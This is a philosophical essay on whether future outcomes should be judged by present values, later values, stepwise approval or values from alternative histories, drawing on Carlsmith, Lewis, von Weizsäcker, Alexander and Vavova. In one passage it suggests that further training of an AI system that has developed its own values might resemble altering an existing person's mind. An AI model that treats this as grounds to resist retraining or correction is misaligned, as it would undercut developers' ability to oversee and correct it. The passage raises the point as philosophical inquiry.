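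Some of Carlsmith's friends would be happy with one perfect experience repeated for ever, or with a life inside a machine that simulated a good one. Yudkowsky gives both as examples of futures that have lost almost all value. The friends and Yudkowsky might agree if they thought about it for long enough, but Carlsmith says that nobody has yet given a good reason to assume they would.

Because people disagree, the standard can settle only some questions. It can rule out Bostrom's economy with nobody in it, since hardly anyone alive would welcome that, even among people who agree on little else. To choose between B and C, they would also need something like a vote or a compromise. Leaving the decision to later people wouldn't avoid the problem, because they will probably disagree too. If they do agree, it may be only because one side won.

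### How distrust can narrow to one person

Carlsmith's example raises the more troubling possibility that, if a slight difference in values is enough to ruin the future, nobody should shape it unless their values are exactly right. Yudkowsky thinks that AIs with the wrong values would ruin it, and he trusts humans more. But human values differ too. Carlsmith points out that even people who agree that the future should contain as much pleasure as possible might disagree slightly about which pleasure is best, and each might then regard the others' ideal universe as nearly worthless. By the same reasoning, a person should trust only themselves, and not for long, because an experience as ordinary as reading a book might slightly change their values by tomorrow.

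Carlsmith doesn't believe this, and he says that Yudkowsky doesn't either. Carlsmith wants to identify the assumptions behind the argument. It assumes that nearly all sufficiently intelligent agents seek power, that some of them will reshape the future with extreme single-mindedness, and that value is fragile under such pressure. It also assumes that no independent truth guides moral reflection, so similar people could reach very different conclusions by reflecting.

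The present-values standard doesn't depend on any of these assumptions. It gives people strong reason to distrust their friends and even their future selves only if value is fragile, meaning that small differences in values lead to disastrous futures. If small differences in values make the future only slightly better or worse, a person loses little by trusting a friend, and less by trusting themselves tomorrow. We can believe that differences of the size found among most humans wouldn't be disastrous and still fear much larger ones. Carlsmith thinks that a great many people, even with complete power, would produce something far better than a universe of paperclips, the standard example of a worthless future.

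We can also reject the assumption that somebody will have complete power. People with different values have lived together partly because none of them had such power, so they have seldom had to find out what their neighbours would do with it. One reader of Carlsmith's essay pointed out that ordinary population growth also fills the world with people who don't share your values and reduces your share of power. If that were enough to make other people a threat, you should prefer a world of 800 million people to one of 8 billion, and the reader doubted that you would.

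However, a balance of power doesn't guarantee a good future. A world divided among several rulers, each devoted to producing a different office supply, would be little better than a world with one such ruler. Carlsmith concludes that people with good values need enough power to protect what they care about, which is much less than they would need to rule everyone else.

Rejecting anti-realism may help less than it seems, since people might not reach the moral truth through reflection even if there is one. And if people did tend to agree after reflection, that would reassure even an anti-realist.

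### The slavery objection

People in the past could also have judged the future by the values they held at the time. Roman slave owners who did so would have counted abolition as a loss, and might have tried to prevent it forever. Most people today think that a standard with this result must be flawed.

Nesov could reply that he is defending our values, and that we can use them to judge Rome's future as well as our own. We would then condemn slavery in both. This is consistent, but a Roman could have said the same about Roman values. If we recommend the present-values standard as a rule for every society, we have to recommend it to the Romans too.

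The result of judging the future by Roman values depends partly on whose values we include. Enslaved people lived in Rome too, and their values were also among those held at the time. In Saint-Domingue, the French colony that became Haiti, enslaved people were the great majority. We would usually have to count only the values of free people to reach a verdict in favour of slavery.

Many free people also had values that counted against slavery. In *The Abolition of Man*, C. S. Lewis described the legitimate moral reformer as someone who shows that a rule conflicts with a principle its defenders consider more fundamental. Abolitionists often argued this way, asking Christians how they could own a brother and asking people who had fought for liberty how they could deny it to others. A slave owner persuaded by such an argument was following his own values further than he had before.

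Other slave owners may have been impossible to persuade, as Aristotle might have been, and anyone who defends judging the future by present values should admit that abolition was a loss by those slave owners' values. We don't have to agree with them, but we may be just as confidently wrong about something, so we have good reason to want later people to be able to correct us.

### Values about how values should change

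Wanting later people to be able to correct us is itself a present value. People care whether their successors will agree with them, but they may also care whether those successors can learn, argue and change their minds.

Suppose Ames and Burke each found a school in 1900, and both believe women should not vote. Ames tells the teachers to teach this view. Burke tells them to show pupils the evidence on both sides and never to punish disagreement. By 2000, the pupils at both schools think women should vote. Ames has failed, but Burke, though disappointed about the vote, would have achieved something that mattered more, a school where pupils think for themselves. If Burke's pupils still opposed votes for women because the teachers beat anyone who disagreed, Burke would think the school had gone badly wrong, even though the pupils shared Burke's opinion.

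Burke judges by present values throughout. Yudkowsky makes a similar point about people who want the future to be wonderful and surprising. Even if they feel they have risen above merely human values, their wish for surprise is one of those values, and a mind that wanted only paperclips wouldn't share it. To change for the better, people need some idea of what would be better, and they have to start from the ideas they already have.

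Nesov also leaves room for values to change. One of his readers compared humanity's values to its musical tastes, a collage that changes as people join and leave, and thought that nobody should try to freeze them at one point. Nesov replied that people who have learned more can look back at a decision and see that they should have made a different one. Anyone who expects to learn in this way has reason not to treat their present opinions as final. The post condemns uncontrolled drift, which has no such connection with learning.

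This also answers much of the objection about slavery. A Roman who shared Burke's priorities could have approved of slavery and still wanted Rome to have citizens who could argue their way to abolition. By that Roman's own values, abolition through argument would have been at least partly a success.

But the answer becomes useless if the wish for learning is too vague. Suppose a third founder, Crane, asks only that the school "grow in wisdom". Whatever the school becomes, its teachers will probably think it has grown wiser. If they come to teach obedience to a dictator, they will call obedience wisdom, and Crane's instructions will give no grounds for objecting. So Crane has in effect adopted the later-values standard.

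Lewis's view has a similar problem. He compared good moral reform to the way a great poet changes a language, from within and in its own spirit, unlike a theorist who wants to overhaul its spelling for commercial convenience. The comparison is attractive, but Lewis thought only people formed by a moral tradition could know which changes its spirit required, and such people can disagree. Abolitionists and pious slave owners had both grown up with the Bible and thought they understood it.

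One test for vagueness is to ask which futures a person would reject even if the people in them called the change learning. Burke would reject one in which teachers hid the evidence or punished dissent. Burke might also need some limits on the result, because pupils could argue freely and honestly and still conclude that other people's pain doesn't matter. If Burke would accept that conclusion, Burke's present values rule out very little as long as the debate was free. If Burke would reject it, Burke wants to hold at least one opinion fixed. Most people would probably let later people overturn some of their opinions, such as their views about dress, but not others, such as their objection to torture.

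### Judging the future and controlling it

People can judge that a future would be worse and still have no right to prevent it. Parents might think their adult daughter's life would be better without her religion, but they have no right to lock her in her room until she gives it up. Likewise, judging the future by present values doesn't settle what people may do to bring about the future they prefer, and some of the discomfort with this standard is discomfort with people controlling the future.

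In a classic statement of this worry, Lewis argued that what we call humanity's power over nature is really the power of some people over others. For example, people who own aeroplanes can refuse to carry passengers and can drop bombs on those below. This power is also held by earlier generations over later ones. If one generation could use selective breeding and a perfect science of psychology to make its descendants whatever it pleased, everyone born later would be subject to its choices, however wonderful the machines they inherited. Even within that generation, the power would belong to a small group of planners, whom Lewis called the Conditioners.

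Parents and teachers have always tried to shape children, but Lewis saw two differences between them and the Conditioners. First, earlier educators mostly failed to shape children as they intended. John Locke wanted children to have leaky shoes and no turn for poetry, and Lewis was grateful to the mothers, nurses and children who frustrated such plans. Second, earlier educators believed that the morality they taught also applied to themselves. The Conditioners would regard morality as something they could manufacture, so it could not help them choose which morality to make, and they would have only their own impulses to go on. Lewis compared the earlier educators to old birds teaching young birds to fly, and thought the Conditioners would treat later people roughly as a poultry keeper treats chickens.

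Carlsmith, in *On the abolition of man*, takes Lewis's warning seriously but rejects much of his argument. People who believe their values are a natural product of their brains still have those values. If they could decide whether later people would love joy or cruelty, they could choose joy because they love it now. Lewis would object that a value can't be used to judge itself. Carlsmith answers that people would be using their present love of joy to judge what later people might love.

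He also thinks Lewis was wrong to assume that earlier people's influence makes later people less free. Suppose you create Bob, knowing that he will love joy and use a powerful machine to produce it. Bob can think about what to do for as long as he likes, and nobody will stop him from making paperclips instead. You caused his values, but everyone's values have causes, and you can predict his choice just as his friends could, because you know what he cares about.

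For Carlsmith, it matters more whether you are creating someone or changing someone who already exists. In his boulder example, creating Bob instead of someone who would love paperclips brainwashes nobody. But if Alice already exists and loves paperclips, altering her brain in her sleep until she cares about joy overrides what she wants. As Parfit showed, our influence on distant generations mostly determines who will exist, so it is rarely brainwashing. But it can still be wrong. Carlsmith thinks a dictator who filled the future with happy, loyal copies of himself could be a tyrant even if he never altered anybody's mind.

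The distinction is also less clear for children, whose values are still forming and whose parents can't avoid shaping them. It may also matter for AI systems, which developers train through repeated adjustments. If a system came to have values and interests of its own during training, further training might be more like altering Alice than creating Bob.

When people already exist, we can influence their values in better and worse ways. Carlsmith asks whether they consent, understand what they are getting into and are free to leave. He would happily let someone try to change his moral views with thought experiments, but wouldn't let them adjust his neurons directly. These limits apply even to someone whose values are right. A Christian who is certain that Christianity is true, for example, can still disapprove of the Inquisition.

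Carlsmith allows exceptions for defending other people. He thinks that if a Nazi is about to kill five children, it would be permissible to stop him with a dart that made him permanently kind. The dart is justified because the Nazi is about to kill, not because his values differ from yours. You could not use it on a neighbour who peacefully stacks boxes of paperclips in her garden, even if you thought she was wasting her life.

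Even if planners left later people's values entirely alone, other people, chance and natural selection would go on influencing them. Carlsmith sees no reason to think that these influences are better in principle than deliberate ones, since nature produced smallpox and parasitic wasps as well as our capacity to care about them. He grants that chance and selection are less likely than human planning to lead to some people dominating others. That is a reason for planners to hold back, even when they expect later values to be worse than their own.

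## Approval at every step of a long change

A society's values can end up far from where they began without anyone planning it. Each generation may make ordinary decisions that are improvements by its own values, and together these may produce a world that the first generation would hardly recognise. One possible justification for such a change is that the people alive at each step preferred it. This applies the present-values standard afresh at every step. It avoids the main weakness of approval after the fact, since people approved of each step before it could shape them.

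The German economist Carl Christian von Weizsäcker has worked on this problem since 1971. Economists usually judge an economy by how well it satisfies people's preferences, which they assume are fixed. If the economy changes those preferences, judging it this way is like measuring a table with a rod whose length depends on the table. In *Freedom, Wealth and Adaptive Preferences* (2013), von Weizsäcker argues that preferences can still serve as a measure if we know how they change. He restated the theory in a book, *Freedom and Adaptive Preferences* (2024). It mainly concerns a single consumer whose tastes depend on past consumption. Applying it to a society's values is an extension, because the people who take the last step of a change may not be the people who took the first.

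### Improvement sequences

An **improvement sequence** is a series of steps, each of which people prefer to staying put, given the preferences they have when they take it. If people who are used to A prefer B, they move to B and get used to it. If they then prefer C to B, they move to C. Neither step depends on whether people used to A would have liked C.

**Status-quo-favouring preferences** are preferences that shift toward what one is used to. The exact condition is that, for any two options, if people used to the first prefer the second, then people used to the second also prefer it. For example, someone living in Berlin who would rather live in Paris will still prefer Paris after moving there. Fixed preferences also meet the condition. Von Weizsäcker calls all such preferences "adaptive", a word that many philosophers reserve for Jon Elster's case of people who stop wanting what they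 can't have.

If preferences favour the status quo, people who want a change beforehand will approve of it afterwards, but people may also come to approve of a change they would have refused. Von Weizsäcker gives the example of the Prussian kings, who went to great trouble to make their subjects eat potatoes. Once the subjects were used to potatoes, they preferred them to other staple foods. Introducing potatoes was not a step in an improvement sequence, because people did not want it at the time. Approval beforehand is therefore the stricter test, and under this condition there is no need to require approval afterwards as well.

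### Small steps and large ones

People with such preferences may prefer A when they are used to A and B when they are used to B, so neither group would want to switch directly. But there may be a route from A to B by small steps, each of them an improvement, and no such route from B to A. Von Weizsäcker suggests that B is then, in a certain sense, better than A.

Suppose people listen to 100 hours of live music and 100 hours of recorded music a year. When someone proposes a change, they divide the new amount of each kind by the amount they are used to, which gives a ratio *s* for live music and *r* for recorded music. They accept the change if 1/*r* + 1/*s* is less than 2. This makes losses hard to compensate for. Nobody would accept losing half their live music at once, however much recorded music they got in return, because 1/*s* would already be 2. After each change, they get used to the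 new amounts and judge the next proposal against those.

| | Live hours | Recorded hours | 1/*r* + 1/*s* | Live × recorded |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Start | 100 | 100 | | 10,000 |
| Step 1 | 84 | 125 | 1.990 | 10,500 |
| Step 2 | 71 | 156 | 1.984 | 11,076 |
| Step 3 | 60 | 195 | 1.983 | 11,700 |

The listeners accept all three steps, but they would have refused 60 live hours and 195 recorded hours if someone had offered them that at the start, because the sum would have been about 2.18. They would have wanted more than 300 recorded hours to go straight to 60 live ones.

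The listeners also can't get back to the start through a series of changes they accept. When 1/*r* + 1/*s* is less than 2, the average of the two fractions is below 1, so their product is also below 1 and *r* × *s* is above 1. Every change the listeners accept therefore raises the product in the last column. This product ranks all the combinations regardless of what anyone is used to.

Von Weizsäcker proves two theorems that extend this result to a wide range of preferences. The first is that status-quo-favouring preferences rule out improvement sequences that circle back to their starting point, provided the preferences meet three conditions:

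- **Continuity** means that if people prefer one bundle of goods to another, they still do after a small enough change in the bundles or in their preferences.
- **Non-satiation** means that people always prefer a bundle with more of every good.
- **Regularity** concerns indifference curves, which join bundles that a person likes equally. With two goods, if two different sets of preferences give different curves through the same bundle, those curves don't meet anywhere else. With more goods, it must also be possible to replace a roundabout improvement sequence with a more direct one.

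The second theorem is that if no sequence of improvements returns to its starting bundle, there is a fixed ranking of all the bundles. Bundle *y* ranks above bundle *x* exactly when people used to *x* can reach *y* by improvements. In the music example, this is the ranking by the product.

The second theorem also assumes that if prices and income stay the same, people's purchases eventually settle on the same bundle, whatever they were used to at first. The listeners meet this assumption, since they would always end up spending half their music budget on each kind. But it excludes path dependence in the long run. Von Weizsäcker also discusses people whose starting tastes permanently affect where they end up. He thinks they will very likely settle on a bundle that is better than its near neighbours but not the best they could afford. The theorem as stated doesn't provide a ranking for these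 people, but a society whose values depend on its path is more like them than like the listeners.

### Why attachment to the familiar helps

Von Weizsäcker (2005), in *The Welfare Economics of Adaptive Preferences*, explains why resistance to change makes a series of changes more trustworthy. People attached to what they have will leave it only for something substantially better. Once they have moved, they become attached to the new situation, and the old one loses some of its appeal. They would then go back only if doing so were a large enough improvement to overcome the new attachment.

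The other kind of people like change for its own sake. Whatever they leave behind starts to look attractive again, so someone could lead them through a series of changes, each of which they see as an improvement, and back to where they started.

Von Weizsäcker also gives a short proof for cases where we can score people's satisfaction on a single scale. He assumes that people in any situation are most satisfied once they are used to it. Each step in an improvement sequence then raises the score, and getting used to the new situation either raises it further or leaves it unchanged. People therefore can't return to their starting point, where the score was lower.

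### A circle of approved steps

Without the conditions, though, preferences that favour the status quo can lead people back to where they started. Von Weizsäcker shows this with three options, A, B and C. Suppose, for example, that a city can build its transport around trams (A), cars (B) or bicycles (C).

People used to trams rank cars first, trams second and bicycles last. They are tired of timetables but don't want to pedal up hills. People used to cars rank bicycles first, cars second and trams last, because they hate traffic jams but have come to value leaving whenever they like. People used to bicycles rank trams first, bicycles second and cars last. They want to stay dry but can no longer bear the noise of cars.

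The city moves from trams to cars, then to bicycles, and then back to trams. People who are used to trams or cars prefer cars to trams. People who are used to cars or bicycles prefer bicycles to cars, and people who are used to bicycles or trams prefer trams to bicycles. These preferences favour the status quo by the definition above. People therefore approve of every move both before and after they make it, yet the city pays to rebuild its streets three times and ends up where it started.

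No fixed ranking of the kind in the second theorem is possible here, because it would have to place cars above trams, bicycles above cars, and trams above bicycles. Approval at every step also cannot show that the last state is better than the first, since they are the same state.

The circle doesn't contradict the first theorem, because that theorem concerns goods whose amounts can vary smoothly. Its proof has to replace steps in a sequence with intermediate ones, and there are none between three separate technologies. These options arguably satisfy the continuity condition, but only trivially, since there are no small changes that could upset a preference. Von Weizsäcker calls continuity essential to his proof and notes that he can't simply carry the theorem over to goods that come only in whole numbers.

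A real city can mix trams and bicycles in any proportion. If its people's preferences over all the mixtures met the theorem's conditions, they could not form this circle. But the theorem doesn't rule out circles for choices that allow no mixture, such as which side of the road a country drives on or whether the world discovers how to build nuclear weapons.

Giving the city's preferences scores, again invented, shows what has gone wrong.

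| | Trams | Cars | Bicycles |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| People used to trams | 6 | 7 | 5 |
| People used to cars | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| People used to bicycles | 7 | 5 | 6 |

When people used to trams get cars, their satisfaction rises from 6 to 7, then falls back to 6 as they get used to cars. The same happens when they switch to bicycles and then back to trams, so they can always look forward to a 7 from the next change, even though they return to 6 each time.

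This can't happen under the short proof's assumption that people are most satisfied with a situation once they are used to it. That assumption rules out circles even among three separate options. So to judge whether a series of technological changes was real progress, it would help to know whether the gain from each step lasted. We can't learn this from rankings alone, because people can go on preferring cars to trams after the pleasure of having a car has worn off. We would need to compare satisfaction across people with different preferences, and Bykvist did not assume that this is possible.

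### Ending where the starting values object

Even a sequence of changes without circles can end somewhere that the people at the start would hate. In the music example, twenty small steps of equal proportion could take the listeners from 100 hours each of live and recorded music to 20 hours of live music and 600 of recorded music. They would accept every step, although at the start they would not have given up 80 hours of live music for any amount of recorded music. The fixed ranking still places the end above the start, because it reflects only whether people can get there by steps they approve of.

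Scott Alexander tells a more alarming story in *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* (2012). Someone offers Gandhi a million dollars to take a pill that would turn him into an unstoppable murderer. He refuses because he doesn't want anyone to die. Then he gets the same offer for a weaker pill, which would reduce his reluctance to murder by only 1%. He accepts, because a man with 99% of Gandhi's reluctance is still very unlikely to kill anyone, and the money could save lives.

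Gandhi might decide that he could safely take five of these pills and no more. But the man who decides about the sixth pill has only 95% of Gandhi's reluctance to kill. He still doesn't want to become a murderer, but dropping to 90% wouldn't seem a disaster to him, and he finds the original Gandhi a little self-righteous. If every Gandhi is comfortable with a successor who is 5% more murderous, he will keep taking pills until he is killing people. If each pill removes a hundredth of his original reluctance, after a hundred pills he will have $100 million and no reluctance left.

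This is an improvement sequence, since each Gandhi prefers taking the next pill to stopping. It never returns to an earlier state, and the final Gandhi has no complaint about it. Only the earlier Gandhis would object to the sequence, and none of them would object to his own next step.

Refusing the first pill seems excessive, because it means turning down a million dollars to avoid a change that hardly anyone would notice. Alexander suggests that Gandhi should instead pick a stopping point in advance and give himself a reason not to pass it. He could swear to take only five pills, or give his most valuable possessions to a friend who will destroy them if he takes a sixth. Alexander calls such a boundary a Schelling fence. It may be arbitrary, but it works if people treat it as special. Without one, a Gandhi who foresees the whole series should treat the first pill as a decision about all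 hundred.

Alexander thinks real slippery slopes resemble this story when changing a rule also changes people's opinions about how to change the rules. He suggests that the Catholic Church may resist giving up one traditional practice because people who saw it go would lose respect for tradition and want to give up other practices.

A society has a harder time building fences than Gandhi does. The Gandhi who is 95% reluctant may want a fence of his own at 90%, and he can argue that his judgement is as good as his predecessor's. Later generations can argue the same, and can add that they never swore the oath. A fence also stops good changes as well as bad ones. A Roman who valued slavery and foresaw a long series of small reforms ending in abolition would have had as much reason to build a fence as Gandhi does. So a sequence isn't necessarily bad just because people with the original values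 would object to its outcome, though their objection does show that approval at each step can't substitute for approval of the whole.

### Preferring the whole sequence

Von Weizsäcker tries to connect the two with his Improvement Axiom. Under this axiom, people prefer an improvement sequence to staying where they are, provided they expect that no improvement sequence will lead back to its start. He considers this a weak assumption, because people want improvements even when they know their wants will change along the way.

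Gandhi is a counterexample, because he would accept the first pill but refuse a contract for all hundred. One could reply that he knows exactly where the pills lead, whereas people are generally bad at predicting their future preferences, as von Weizsäcker himself says. That may explain why people start improvement sequences. But if they agree to a sequence only because they can't see where it ends, their agreement does little to justify the outcome.

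The economist Christoph Vanberg made a related objection in a comment, *Adaptive preferences, normative individualism, and individual liberty* (2014). The axiom is plausible for someone learning to enjoy the piano, but much less so for someone acquiring a taste for alcohol or tobacco. A smoker may prefer each cigarette to going without and become more attached to smoking over time. A non-smoker who foresaw this might still prefer never to start.

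Christoph Vanberg also points out that the axiom introduces a new kind of preference. Elsewhere in the theory, people compare what they could consume at one time, but under the axiom they compare whole sequences. To conclude that the end of a sequence is better than the beginning, an economist needs the further, unstated principle that if people prefer a sequence, its last state counts as better than its first, even if they don't think so at the start. This is a strong assumption, because the listener in the music example might happily choose the gradual route, with its many small gains, and still think the last state worse than the first.

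The principle could also be used to justify coercion. If the end of the sequence really is better, an economist might advise a government to skip the intermediate steps and impose it, as when a parent forces a child to practise the piano. Von Weizsäcker wants to defend a free society, in which a person's choice is legitimate simply because that person made it. Christoph Vanberg replies that if choices are legitimate for that reason, nobody needs a ranking of what is truly better, and it makes no difference whether preferences favour the status quo.

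They also disagree about the evidence. *Adaptive Preferences and Institutional Stability* (2014), the article the comment responds to, treats preferences that favour the status quo as a prerequisite for stable and legitimate institutions. The longer 2013 paper calls the success of Western society "proof", in quotation marks, that people have such preferences. Christoph Vanberg accepts that the theory captures something real about habits, but says behaviour could be fairly predictable for other reasons. Stable institutions are evidence against the idea that people always tire of what they have, but they leave many other possibilities open. It is also awkward to use the success of Western society as evidence for the theory, because the theory is supposed to help us evaluate that success.

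Another economist, Viktor Vanberg (2014), doesn't use a ranking in *Evolving Preferences and Welfare Economics*. He would judge a society by whether people choose its arrangements voluntarily and with good information, rather than by how well it serves their interests as an economist would calculate them. He calls this approach choice individualism. People can only choose according to the preferences they have now, so he doesn't regard changing preferences as a special problem. Advisers may warn people that their tastes will change but may not overrule them. If we set aside the harm to his future victims, this view allows each Gandhi to take his pill as long as he knows what it does.

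This is a reasonable answer to who should decide, but it is less useful for judging a long change after it has happened. In the tram city, people could end up back where they started even if every choice were voluntary and well informed.

Even an informed choice may not be fully a person's own. In an experiment by Halpern and colleagues (2013), terminally ill patients chose between comfort care and treatment to prolong their lives. Among patients whose form had comfort care already ticked, 77% chose it, compared with 66% of those whose form had both boxes blank and 43% of those whose form had life-prolonging treatment ticked. The researchers then explained that they had assigned the forms at random and invited everyone to reconsider, but only 2 of 132 patients changed their choice. Some may have had no strong preference. But if each new technology arrives as the default, people may accept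 every step of a long series of changes that they would not have chosen without a default.

In another paper in 2014, von Weizsäcker proposed his own safeguard, which is competition among the influences on people's preferences. He would accept those preferences as a standard as long as no single influence had a monopoly over forming them. Competition helps because someone who has met both smokers and people who gave up smoking is better placed to decide about cigarettes. But more influences and more options can also overwhelm people, who may then accept the default option. The economist Amartya Sen distinguishes the freedom of having good options from freedom in how a person chooses, which includes being able to question prevailing norms. Neither information nor competition guarantees that second kind of freedom. People also need the time, education and confidence to examine what they have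 come to want, and a sequence of changes can gradually erode these, as the pills erode Gandhi's objection to murder.

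## Judging an outcome by the values of other possible histories

People who have lost the means to examine their own wants could use an outside opinion. Approval at every step can't provide one, because the same history shaped everyone who approves. Under the cross-path standard, we judge the outcome by the values of people from histories that never happened, such as the inhabitants of a world without books. The main reason to consult them is the worry that we hold our own values only because of the path we happened to be on. Consulting them may still seem strange, since nobody holds their values and no outcome can please or hurt them.

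### Where our values came from

G. A. Cohen, who argued for keeping valuable things that already exist, worried about why he held one of his own beliefs, a story retold in *Irrelevant Influences* (Vavova 2016). In 1961 he chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school because Europe sounded more exciting than Massachusetts. He came to accept the analytic/synthetic distinction, which separates sentences that are true because of what their words mean, such as "all bachelors are unmarried", from sentences whose truth also depends on how the world is. He later noticed that philosophers of his generation who had studied at Oxford tended to accept the distinction, while those who had studied at Harvard tended to reject it, although both groups knew the same arguments. He seemed to accept it because he had gone to Oxford, and that is no reason to think the distinction is sound.

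Moral values probably depend on upbringing at least as much. Srinivasan (2019), in *Genealogy, Epistemology and Worldmaking*, imagines a "shadow me" who grew up in a different history with the opposite values and finds them just as obviously right. It is hard to say why the shadow should be the one who is mistaken.

Sharon Street argued in 2006 that evolution raises a similar problem for the whole species. Natural selection favoured ancestors who cared for their children and returned favours, because they left more descendants. Darwin had supposed that if people grew up under the same conditions as hive bees, unmarried females would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers. In Street's view, a moral realist must either accept that our values match the moral truth only by coincidence, if at all, or claim that evolution favoured people who could see the moral truth. She argued that the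 second option explains the evidence less well than the simpler account that these values helped our ancestors leave more descendants. Street concluded that realism is false, but she did not conclude that people should stop caring for their children.

### When contingency should weaken a belief

Showing that someone would have believed otherwise in another history can't be enough to discredit their belief. In *The Archimedean Urge*, Srinivasan gives the usual reply of philosophers in her tradition, which is that all of people's beliefs depend on contingent facts, including when and where they were born. If that discredited one belief, it would discredit every belief.

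Roger White suggested in 2010 that the problem is disagreement. On this view, Cohen should worry because able philosophers at Harvard think he is wrong, and his choice of university gives him no further reason to worry. Vavova disagrees. If a dictator had brainwashed everyone into the same opinion, nobody would dissent, but people who found out about the brainwashing should still lose confidence in that opinion. This matters for technological change because a technology that spreads everywhere may leave no dissenters.

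Vavova's own answer starts from an imaginary experiment. You watch a short video, read some data about whether pets help chronically ill elderly patients, and become convinced that they do. The experimenters then tell you that hidden cues in the video led half the participants to misread the data, and that they can't say which half you were in. You can't reasonably argue that because pets do help, you must be in the half that wasn't misled. An experimenter could dismiss the thought that she had been manipulated too, because it is merely possible that she was, whereas there is a 50% chance that you were.

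She concludes that people should lose confidence in a belief to the extent that they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken. A reason is independent if it doesn't rely on the belief itself or on their arguments for it. Cohen thought Harvard would have trained him just as well as Oxford. If there is a fact about whether the distinction is sound, one of two equally good schools was leading its students astray, and he had no independent reason to think it was Harvard. So he should have become less confident. He would have had an independent reason if he had known that Harvard's professors were charismatic and Oxford's were bores, since Harvard's students would then have been more likely to follow their teachers uncritically.

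Vavova does not require people to prove independently that they are reliable. White had objected that this requirement leads to scepticism about nearly everything, since nobody can check all their beliefs without relying on some of them. If everything Cohen believed had rested on the analytic/synthetic distinction, setting it aside would have left him with nothing to judge his situation by, so under Vavova's principle he could have kept believing in the distinction.

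The same limit applies to moral values. Someone who doubts a single opinion, such as that burial shows the dead more respect than cremation, can use the rest of their morality to assess it. Someone who doubts their whole outlook has much less left to assess it with. The argument from contingency is therefore weakest against the people whose values differ most from those they would have held in other possible histories.

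Srinivasan is more pessimistic than Vavova about finding neutral ground. Suppose a critic tells her that she would not be a feminist if she had been educated differently. She can reply that her feminism rests on reflection about women's experiences, not on what her teachers told her. The critic will answer that she ranks her method above other people's only because she is already a feminist. Neither can settle which method is better without relying on the beliefs in dispute. The same challenge applies to the critic, because ideas about what counts as knowledge also depend on where people studied.

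Srinivasan thinks that people who keep their disputed values must see themselves as lucky in their history. This is sometimes easy to accept. William Paley, who died before Darwin was born, believed that living things showed intelligent design, but he would probably have changed his mind if he had seen Darwin's evidence. Other cases are harder. Srinivasan doubts that she could persuade a sincere Catholic theologian by argument alone that homosexuality is permissible. She can still think that she knows it is, but her only reason for thinking that she is the lucky one is the belief in dispute. She also warns that people have often claimed this kind of luck to justify dominating others.

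Bernard Williams did not think it was a problem that our values depend on our history. He argued that the same history made us who we are, and that we don't stand outside all possible outlooks and choose among them. Srinivasan answers that although people have to start from their present outlook, they can still move to a different one.

Contingency is most troubling when people on another path seem to have been as well placed to judge as we are, setting aside the question in dispute. It is less troubling when we can explain their opinion by a fault that both sides would recognise. Suppose free citizens in a slaveholding industrial society think slavery does little harm, but their government bans everything that slaves write. We can see that the ban makes them poor judges of the harm without first assuming that slavery is wrong.

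Vavova's verdict on Cohen also assumes there is something to be mistaken about. A football fan in London who would have supported another team if born in Liverpool has made no error. An anti-realist may think some values are like this, though such a value can still rest on a false belief or conflict with something the person cares about more. Schoenfield (2014), in *Permission to Believe*, defends a related view about beliefs. If the same evidence sometimes permits more than one rational response, learning that we would have responded differently elsewhere need not always trouble us.

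In other cases, learning what influenced a belief rightly worries people but doesn't justify giving the belief up. Yarandi (2023), in *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors*, argues that they then have a reason to act on the worry. One way is to work out what people in other possible histories would say, and why.

### A single rival

Suppose we compare A only with B. People on path A rated A at 9 and B at 4, while people on path B rated B at 9 and A at 2. Each group disapproves of the other's outcome, so consulting both doesn't settle which is better. B was rated higher by people on path A than A was by people on path B, but that may only be because people on path B judge more harshly.

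Comparing an outcome with one other possible history can be enough to judge it if people in both histories would favor the same outcome. Howard (2015), in *Transforming Others*, discusses parents who justify a decision by saying that their child will be glad of it. Howard thinks this proves little by itself. The parents have a good justification if the child would reasonably be glad of the decision and would reasonably have regretted the opposite one. Clean water probably meets this test for a society, since people who have it are glad of it and people without it would wish for it.

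The test often doesn't settle which choice is better. A deaf child could grow up glad to have a cochlear implant or glad not to have one. Howard infers only that the parents need other grounds for deciding, not that the choices are equally good. Milo, the bored boy in *The Phantom Tollbooth*, would by contrast regret either choice, because he longs to be out of school when he is in it and in school when he is out.

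Howard also asks whether we can trust the gladness. She retells the journalist A. J. Liebling's story of an old circus clown who blessed his father for breaking his legs in childhood so that he would walk comically. The father could have predicted his son's approval. But he should also have seen that it might be an adaptive preference in Elster's sense, because the son might have stopped wanting the many lives that broken legs ruled out. A son with sound legs would also have been glad, without the same reason to doubt his gladness, so the father should have left his son's legs alone.

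Howard warns against asking which son would be gladder. The father's choice helps determine what his son will value, so each son would measure his gladness by different values.

### Several rivals

With more histories, we can combine their ratings. Here are the three path rows from the original table, followed by three ways of combining them. For now, we again assume that a 7 means the same whoever gives it.

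| | Outcome A | Outcome B | Outcome C |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| People on path A | 9 | 4 | 3 |
| People on path B | 2 | 9 | 5 |
| People on path C | 1 | 6 | 9 |
| Equal average | 4 | 6.3 | 5.7 |
| Average with weights of 0.7, 0.15 and 0.15 | 6.75 | 5.05 | 4.2 |
| Average without each path's rating of itself | 1.5 | 5 | 4 |

B wins if people on all three paths get equal weight. A wins once path A's weight passes about 0.55, with the rest split equally between the other two. So the result depends on how we weight the histories, most of which never happened.

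There are endlessly many possible histories, and weighting each by how likely it was would keep the far-fetched ones from counting for much. But if path A was 70% likely because its technology made armies stronger, its people would get most of the say in judging their own world. This is close to ratification, except that values count because they were likely to win, not because they won.

Equal weights avoid this, but the result depends on how we count histories. Suppose path A could have gone four slightly different ways, with people who spoke different languages but gave the same ratings. If we count these as four histories, there are six in all, and the equal averages become 6.5 for A, 5.2 for B and 4.3 for C. A now has the highest average, though nobody's ratings have changed. To prevent this, we would have to group similar histories, and people could disagree about which differences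 matter.

We can compare outcomes without a common scale by taking them in pairs and giving each path's values one vote. B then beats both A and C by two votes to one. But voting doesn't always produce a winner. In the city that moved from trams to cars to bicycles and back, each kind of transport would lose to one of the others by two votes to one.

### Leaving out self-approval

The last row of the table leaves out people's ratings of their own path, the three 9s, which we could have predicted on any path. B wins again, and A comes last whatever weights we use, because nobody on the other two paths gives it more than 2. In this example, leaving out these ratings prevents a path from winning only because it produces people who approve of it.

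However, each outcome now has a different set of judges. Suppose people on path A became intolerant and gave both B and C a 0. B would fall from 5 to 3 and C from 4 to 2.5, while A would stay at 1.5, so their intolerance would narrow the gap between A and the other two.

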